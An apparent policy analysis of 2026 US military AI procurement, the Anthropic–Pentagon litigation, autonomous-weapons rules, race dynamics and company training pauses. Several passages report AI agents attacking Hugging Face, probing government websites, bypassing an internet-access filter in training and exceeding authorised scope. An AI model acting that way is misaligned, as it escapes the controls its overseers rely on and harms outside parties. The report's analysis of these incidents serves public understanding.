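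The courts also disagreed over free speech, and the two statutes don't explain that disagreement. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin found direct evidence of this in a memorandum in which Michael complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and in Hegseth's post about its "arrogance". Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk. The D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between the statements and the punishment, and held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

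The two findings about Hegseth's motive differ partly because Lin was also judging the orders posted on 27 February, which went much further than the FASCSA exclusion. A ban on commercial dealings unrelated to the military is hard to explain as a way to get a contract term. But Hegseth signed both formal designations on the same day, after the same quarrel, so the findings are still difficult to reconcile.

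### Refusing to buy and punishing a refusal

Both rulings leave the government free not to buy Claude. Anthropic never disputed this, and Lin said the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. The difficult question is what more the government may do to a company that turns down its terms.

A manufacturer that sells radios to the army and to taxi companies might use Claude to write software for both. If the Pentagon simply stopped buying Claude, the manufacturer could go on using it in all its work. Under the FASCSA exclusion, it may have to stop using Claude for the army's radios but can still use it for the taxi radios. Under Hegseth's February order, it would have had to stop doing business with Anthropic or lose the army as a customer.

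Lin struck down that last kind of ban. The government conceded that no statute authorised it, and she found that Trump's order to all federal agencies was also unlawful retaliation. She had made her block on these measures permanent by 12 October, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company hadn't shown that he clearly lacked the authority. The D.C. Circuit upheld the middle kind of exclusion, a purchasing decision that also binds the Pentagon's other suppliers in their work for it.

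Anthropic estimated that the designation and related restrictions, if fully enforced, would cost it at least half of its defence-related revenue and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Judge Lin temporarily blocked them on 26 March, so the company's growth since then doesn't show that they would have been harmless. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A smaller developer that depended on military customers might not survive the same treatment, so it would find it harder to refuse.

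The exact reach of the exclusion is still unclear. Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon hadn't posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly and might be claiming more power over contractors' own systems than FASCSA gives it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether supply-chain risks would now include a haulage company that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. The majority's definition doesn't obviously exclude either, although the Pentagon would still have to find that removing the supplier was necessary for national security.

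The D.C. Circuit held that the president and the secretary "must determine how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*), so under present law they decide for the armed forces. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to control weapons or whether the law on surveillance is adequate, and Congress could still restrict either use.

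### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of hostility or bad motive. Foretek (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. That claim is hard to accept, because many companies supply the Pentagon with software that they also control.

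Courts rarely grant petitions for rehearing. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The petition was still pending in late November, and the exclusion stays in force in the meantime.

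The Pentagon hasn't softened its position. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions in the court record, and RedState reports that Anthropic allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for weapons development. Michael also said the Pentagon doesn't use Claude for "war activities", although it had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In May, he had called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software vulnerabilities.

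## Procurement rules as a means of control

The clause that Anthropic refused was part of a wider policy. A government that buys AI can set standard terms for every supplier at once, usually without a new act of Congress. Those terms can determine which companies may bid, what uses they must allow, how the buyer tests a model, who may change it after delivery and how the buyer drops a supplier. The United States has separate terms for its armed forces and its civilian agencies, and the two sets diverged during 2026.

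### The January directive

On 9 January Hegseth sent senior officers and officials a strategy for an "AI-first" fighting force. It requires the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. LexBlog pointed out that the Pentagon announced this language before publishing it. The exact wording matters because permission to use a model for any lawful purpose doesn't settle whether the supplier must retrain a model that refuses lawful requests.

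The memo also requires suppliers to make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when choosing between bids. If the Pentagon took all four of Google's autumn releases, it would need to have the last one, released on 18 November, in use by 18 December, and it would be testing several at once. Hegseth accepts the danger in this, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that doesn't come from a statute.

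The memo also requires programme managers to buy AI systems whose parts another company can replace without the original contractor's help. This could make disputes over usage policies less common, because the Pentagon would have less reason to force unwelcome terms on any supplier if it could swap one model for another in a few weeks.

The Pentagon added further terms in the autumn, when its official in charge of contracting policy sent buyers guidance on the president's demand for "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral AI (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model's output may break these principles. Buyers may also ask for the supplier's acceptable use policy, although under the January memo the Pentagon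 can refuse to be bound by it.

### Terms for civilian agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that much of the federal government buys through. It released a draft AI clause in March, shortly after what Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) calls the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given agencies an irrevocable licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract.

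The draft also barred a system from refusing a request because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", but didn't require the supplier to retrain the model or alter its weights. These two terms are hard to reconcile, because developers train many refusals into the weights. A supplier could have switched off a filter outside the model, left the trained refusals alone and claimed to have complied. The draft let the government and the supplier revise the licence in an individual order, so a company in a strong bargaining position might have negotiated it away.

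The draft was more practical about testing and later changes. Agencies could run their own tests on a system at any time, keep the questions secret, and suspend the system until its supplier fixed any problem. Before withdrawing a model, the supplier had to make a reasonable effort to give agencies 30 days with a major new version, or 15 days with a minor one. It also had to report within seven days any change that weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use. In the Anthropic case, government lawyers worried that a company might secretly alter a later model. Notice and time for testing would protect better against this than an "any lawful use" clause, although a dishonest supplier could still hide a change.

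In *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the advocacy group ARI expressed "grave concerns" about terms including the irrevocable licence, and the industry objected too. In June GSA published a narrower version, in which the licence covered only the work defined in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA also replaced a ban on foreign AI with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, and promised suppliers written notice and a chance to fix problems before it ended a contract for bias. Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia still had complaints in August, including the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

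GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), it applies only when a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. Suppliers must make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy and objectivity, a milder duty than the "unbiased AI principles" in the earlier drafts. But Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that a contractor who builds a product on another company's model may be responsible for meeting the requirements even though it doesn't control the model. The contractor must also pass some requirements on to its subcontractors, so the clause can affect companies that never deal with GSA.

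GSA dropped its proposed broad licence after about three months, while the Pentagon excluded a company for refusing similar terms. One reason for the difference may be that a civilian agency usually knows what it will use a chatbot for. A military can't list in advance everything it might need from a model in a war, so it has a better reason to want broad permission.

### Removing a supplier

The mildest remedy is to end one contract. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office tells agencies to write contracts that let them terminate for default if a supplier refuses to correct a model that breaks the neutrality principles, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026). The memo doesn't bind national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable.

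Exclusion is broader because it can also end a supplier's chances of winning other contracts. Congress has prohibited certain contracts with Chinese military companies, and the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul* adds those prohibitions to the rules for contracting officers in a new section on "Prohibited Sources". The supply-chain law used against Anthropic gives officials more discretion because they decide whether a particular supplier is a risk. Even statutory bans can lead to litigation. In a July revision, the Department of War (2026) cited a federal court's 5 July order in a case that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had brought against it.

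### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its internal policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) still treated the 2023 version as current this July. The directive requires that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the association says has never had a clear definition.

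The directive requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before units receive them. Some weapons are exempt, including some defences that people supervise, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

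A company can't enforce Directive 3000.09, and the secretary can rewrite it. The January memo required the Pentagon's chief AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the memo's aims. The memo doesn't mention the directive, but the reviews the directive requires are departmental policy, so on a plain reading the new board could waive many of them.

### The defence authorisation bill

Congress could prevent this by putting the reviews into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to do so in its version of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027. Most of the AI text in that version comes from a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

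Under the committee's text, human judgment requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and take manual control, and that the system keep records of how it selected its targets. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that weapons work as expected against an adversary that adapts. The administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, so the law could require these reviews while the office lacks enough staff to do them well. The text would also set up a repository for failures and near misses. The committee endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them.

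The text forbids using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. It doesn't forbid using AI to select nuclear targets, a ban Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill. A president could therefore personally decide to launch while relying on an AI system's list of targets, with only minutes to question it. The text's protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

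The House version mainly aims to make purchasing easier in its approach to suppliers' terms. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes it as the more favourable version to industry. The House version would limit the contract clauses that apply to commercial products, which might leave the Pentagon less room to impose special terms on commercial AI services. Both versions would make "government purpose rights" the default in certain contracts, allowing the government to use a supplier's technical information for its own work. This provision is part of the bills' right-to-repair rules and wouldn't necessarily give the Pentagon a right to alter a language model.

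The two chambers also differ over a command for robotic and autonomous systems, which only the Senate version would authorise. On 3 December, without waiting for Congress to agree, the Pentagon published milestones for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by next October. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for it in Congress is doubtful.

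None of this was law on 4 December. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July. The Senate fell ten votes short of the 60 needed to open debate on its own version, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), and committee staff have been negotiating a compromise. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started a procedure that could combine the defence bill with temporary government funding, which runs out on 11 December. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that a possible ban on funding offensive operations against Iran could still prevent a deal. The chip export measures may depend on the same package.

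Both versions expire if Congress hasn't passed a final bill by 3 January. Reed is then in line to chair the Senate committee, so his AI provisions would probably return. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress in October to include strong AI safeguards in this year's bill.

### One disputed use under each rule

Suppose the Army has a drone that uses a commercial model to recognise enemy vehicles. An operator approves each attack until jamming cuts the radio link. The commander wants the drone to choose and attack vehicles by itself for the next ten minutes, but the supplier's usage policy forbids that.

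| Rule | Whether the drone may continue | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's usage policy, if it is part of the contract | No | The supplier, which can grant an exception |
| "Any lawful use" clause | Yes, if the law allows it | The Pentagon, advised by its lawyers |
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, if the weapon passed review for this kind of use | Senior officials, and the secretary above them |
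| Present US law, including the laws of war | Yes, if the attack avoids unlawful harm to civilians | The commander at the time, and possibly a military court later |
| Senate bill, if enacted | Doubtful | Congress, which would have to change the law |

The "any lawful use" clause takes the decision away from the supplier, but the Army would still have to follow the directive, and the reviewers could reject a drone that mistook buses for troop carriers.

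The Senate bill could change the result, because an operator who has lost the radio link can't supervise the drone or stop it. The bill calls for fail-safes that allow manual control, which a ten-minute timer doesn't provide, though the Pentagon might argue that the timer is a sufficient safeguard. Foreign victims can seldom sue, so enforcement would depend mostly on congressional committees, which could examine the records of target selection.

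Contract clauses also can't fix a failure in the middle of an operation. If the supplier had trained the model to refuse and the Army's testers had missed it, the drone might stop attacking as soon as the link failed. The Army could terminate the contract the next morning, but that wouldn't help the commander during those ten minutes.

### The limits of buying power

Purchasing terms bind only companies that want the business. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.15 percent of its annualized revenue in August, so it could afford to lose the contract. The designation and related restrictions threatened it more, because it thought they could cost it billions. The government's leverage over a large developer therefore comes less from what it pays than from its power to keep other military suppliers from doing business with that developer.

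A government may also depend on the companies it buys from. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. Media reports said it was using OpenAI's models more widely but struggling to remove Claude from critical systems. Toh and Mullins also note that other AI companies have made deals that appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models. Although the Pentagon can play a few suppliers against each other, it can't credibly threaten to drop all of them.

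Rules that need only an official's signature are also easy to reverse. President Biden's budget office issued guidance on buying AI in autumn 2024, and President Trump's replaced it about six months later. A new defence secretary could likewise cancel the January memo. Some effects would last longer, because signed contracts normally keep their terms until the parties amend them. Still, a company that disliked "any lawful use" could reasonably wait for the next election.

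Procurement is also a weak control on the pace of development. Even the 30-day rule speeds up only military adoption. In principle, the Pentagon could buy only from companies that waited 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. But a company with Anthropic's revenue would have little reason to fall behind its competitors for a contract worth 0.15 percent of its sales.

### Common terms among allies

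Allied governments that bought on the same terms would have more leverage, and suppliers could satisfy several of them with one set of tests. NATO already sets common standards for ammunition so that one member's rounds fit another's guns. In 2021 its members agreed on principles for the responsible use of military AI, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability. NATO began work on a certification standard in 2023, and its revised AI strategy of 2024 proposed an alliance-wide testing network. Members still write their own contracts, so a company can't yet rely on one certificate to sell to all of them.

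Britain's defence ministry published its own directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers a system from planning to disposal and requires named senior officers to take responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase that leaves about as much to judgement as the American one. The two governments could start with practical matters, such as accepting each other's test results and agreeing how much notice a supplier must give before changing a model.

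American purchasing rules could make this harder. GSA's March draft would have banned AI that non-American companies developed or controlled, including companies in allied countries. It defined American systems as those "developed and produced in the United States", which might have raised doubts about whether even Google's models qualified, since Google DeepMind is based in London. The June draft was milder, but its preference for American suppliers would still have put a French or British developer at a disadvantage.

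The same "any lawful use" clause would also permit different things in different countries. Britain has joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the United States hasn't, so under this clause the American army could use a model to plan an anti-personnel minefield, but British forces could not.

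## Whether competing firms can slow themselves down

Procurement rules have little effect on pace, and no American law requires a licence to train a frontier model. For now, the leading models will advance more slowly only if the companies building them decide to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so in 2026, usually for a few weeks, while competing hard with each other and with Google. Whether they could slow down for longer depends on what a company loses by waiting when its rivals don't.

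### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple mathematical model to describe this problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

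Two numbers determine how dangerous the race is. The first, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping. The second is enmity, e. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds. At e = 1 the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't care who wins.

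The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety. Suppose first that the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the same amount however many rivals it has. But the extra danger only matters if that team wins, which happens one time in n, so teams have more reason to cut safety as their number grows. Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(en), capped at 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take full precautions, while five teams would each choose 2/5, making the chance of disaster 60 percent.

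Now suppose that two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. It would do so, because it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where its rival can't overtake it even by dropping every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. A leader that was ahead by 1 or more could choose complete safety without being overtaken. Knowledge can therefore be harmful in the model, because teams take the biggest risks when they can see that the race is close.

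The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Adding teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner of a large field will probably be strong enough to take precautions and still win. At µ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 1.3 percent to 0.5 percent.

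These percentages aren't forecasts, and several of the model's assumptions don't hold in the real industry. Most importantly, the model assumes that the race ends when one team builds one system. Developers release several models a year, and the company in second place still earns billions, so a short delay does a company much less harm than it would in a race for a single prize. The model would fit better if developers came to believe that the first company to automate AI research would stay ahead for good.

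The model also assumes that safety only slows a company down. Amodei thinks that recruits and customers reward it, and calls the result a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. If such rewards restored half the speed that a company lost to its precautions, the effect would be the same as doubling µ from 2 to 4. With five teams and full enmity, the risk would fall from 60 percent to 20 percent if nobody knew anyone's capability, but only from 67 percent to 45 percent if everyone knew everyone's.

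Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic is therefore drawing its rivals into two races at once, and he calls its idea of the top "woefully inadequate".

Finally, the teams in the model all judge the danger in the same way, whereas a real company may think it is more careful than its rivals. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Roger Dearnaley gives the example of a developer that expects an 80 percent chance of a good outcome if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 percent if somebody else does. Every developer can believe this about itself, and for one that does, stopping alone would be a bad bet even if it had no interest in winning.

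### Anthropic's pledges and delays

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its rivals did. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the race model's prediction for teams that can see each other's progress, in which the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

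Anthropic nevertheless held its Mythos model back from February to June. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches. The delay slowed release more than development, because Anthropic's staff could still use the model. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

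Amodei's September essay argued that the whole industry should slow down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack also alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

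Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. But he committed Anthropic to only one of the three steps he proposes, hosting embedded evaluators. The other two, coordination among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, depend on others. Embedded evaluators do not themselves slow development, though they could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down.

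His rivals quickly expressed support but committed to little. Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the essay but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, as the newsletter writer Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

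Anthropic was speeding up in the same period. METR's researchers, who worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, estimated that its models' ability to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). About 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. The estimate is uncertain, partly because METR found the evidence from staff very hard to interpret. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In the race model, news like this makes rivals hurry. Evaluators can also confirm that a company is taking precautions, which might reassure its rivals, but the model leaves this out.

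On 30 November Amodei announced two further steps. The first was the 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. This would delay a successor by only a little, less than five days, compared with about 30 days for a 90-day wait. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check that Anthropic waits the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model.

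The second step, the delay in pretraining, is a bigger sacrifice. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial". It is nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic rival, and between about an eighth and a quarter of a six- to 12-month lead over China. He said he would extend the delay if the company's progress on safety was still unsatisfactory in January.

Much of Anthropic's other work continued. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, although it is holding back the general release of newer frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker. Google released a model on 18 November, during the delay. There are no reports of a rival postponing a training run in response, but as of 4 December the announcement was only four days old.

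It is hard to know how much the delay slowed Anthropic, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The best evidence that the schedule changed is the share prospectus of 26 October, in which Anthropic told investors it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches, normally a harsh critic, believes the claim because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could settle the question by comparing the company's planned and actual use of its computers.

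### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. On 20 July it found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face earlier that month. On 18 August it said it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error from scores) that was preparing its latest models for deployment. According to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days after that run restarted, the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra to customers.

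OpenAI announced a broader pause in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

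OpenAI gave no date for resuming training and said it would do so only when it was confident in additional safeguards. One commenter, Dearnaley, estimates that OpenAI's safety problems this autumn slowed it about as much as Anthropic's delay slowed Anthropic.

A few days later OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. The earlier GPT-6 Astra was already on the market. Google announced its first Gemini 4 model two days after the report, initially with restricted access.

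A company has commercial reasons to pause after an accident, because a model that attacks strangers can lead to lawsuits and frighten customers. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that it would give up part of its lead when nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence that a company would do this, if Amodei is right that no incident prompted it.

None of these pauses stopped the industry. xAI released Grok 4.6 in August while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together.

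When companies pause separately, the pauses may change who is ahead more than how fast the frontier moves. Suppose the leader stops for six weeks. If its nearest rival is three months behind, the frontier is delayed by six weeks. If the rival is only two weeks behind, it takes the lead after two weeks, so the delay is at most two weeks.

### The employees' letter and the White House accord

Many people inside the companies would like a way to slow down together. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). The signers included Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao.

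The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and it didn't bind the signers' employers. But it does show that senior staff as well as junior staff want a way to slow development. Executives who could delay their own company's next model asked Washington for help, as one would expect if each thought that slowing down alone would mostly benefit a competitor.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, whose formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It sets out four layers of control:

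1. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

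These controls might have caught the failure that led to the Hugging Face attack, and the duty to prevent hacking seems to be a direct response to it. But none of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop its models. A developer that followed all of them could still start a larger training run right away. If an auditor found a serious fault, the company would have to fix it but could keep training in the meantime.

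The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Kumari's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Each company can therefore choose an evaluator that suits it. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead their customers, so it might sue a signatory that falsely claimed to follow the accord, but it would not sue one that openly withdrew.

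In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* calls the safeguards sensible but argues that they won't slow companies down until safety failures hurt them more than racing ahead helps them. These views are compatible, because the accord could make development more careful without slowing it. According to the accord's text, Congress might later turn the controls into law.

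### What competition law allows

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but they would run into legal trouble if they used those meetings to agree on a slower pace. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that rival teams could escape a dangerous race by making agreements or merging, but competition law restricts both. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

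The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output. They judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promised each other not to start a training run before July, a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output, because customers would wait longer for better models.

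Safety would be a weak antitrust defence for AI companies that agreed to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court held that because Congress had decided in favour of competition, the engineers couldn't defend their ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would do better to argue that a shared set of tests gives customers a product they can trust, since courts can weigh that benefit. That argument would be harder to make for an agreement simply to wait.

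European law is more explicit, prohibiting agreements that limit "technical development" as well as production. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Before allowing AI developers to agree to slow down, a regulator would have to accept that holding back a technology they consider dangerous is different from holding back one that protects the public, as the carmakers did.

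Each company may still slow down on its own, even if it hopes the others will follow. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all, and they can usually share safety research and develop common tests. But Trump's signature on the accord doesn't protect any further agreement from antitrust law. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' informal approval gave oil companies no immunity. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it doesn't plan to sue, but states and customers could still sue, and customers who won would receive three times their losses.

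A president who wanted a slowdown could offer companies stronger protection. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and it gives participants a defence against competition claims. In 2020 the first Trump administration used this power to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. An agreement to build less would be an odd use of a law that mostly exists to increase supply, and Trump opposes a slowdown. A law that made every company wait would be simpler, because companies that obey a statute aren't making an agreement with each other, so the competition-law problem wouldn't arise.

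### The pull of money

Anthropic's public share sale in November gave it more money to survive a delay, but also added shareholders who might object to one. The sale was the largest initial public offering on record, raising $81 billion, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In its prospectus, the company warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

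The shares rose 15.9 percent on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay. At most, the rise suggests that investors didn't think six weeks would do serious damage, not that they like caution. They had known about a delay since October. The Business Times noted that the stock had fallen the week before, and index funds had to buy it on the 30th because it was joining MSCI's global indexes.

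Shareholders would have trouble using the courts to force Anthropic to move faster, because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. But investors can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for the company to raise money and make employees' stock worth less. A company whose shares were falling might also lose researchers to a faster rival.

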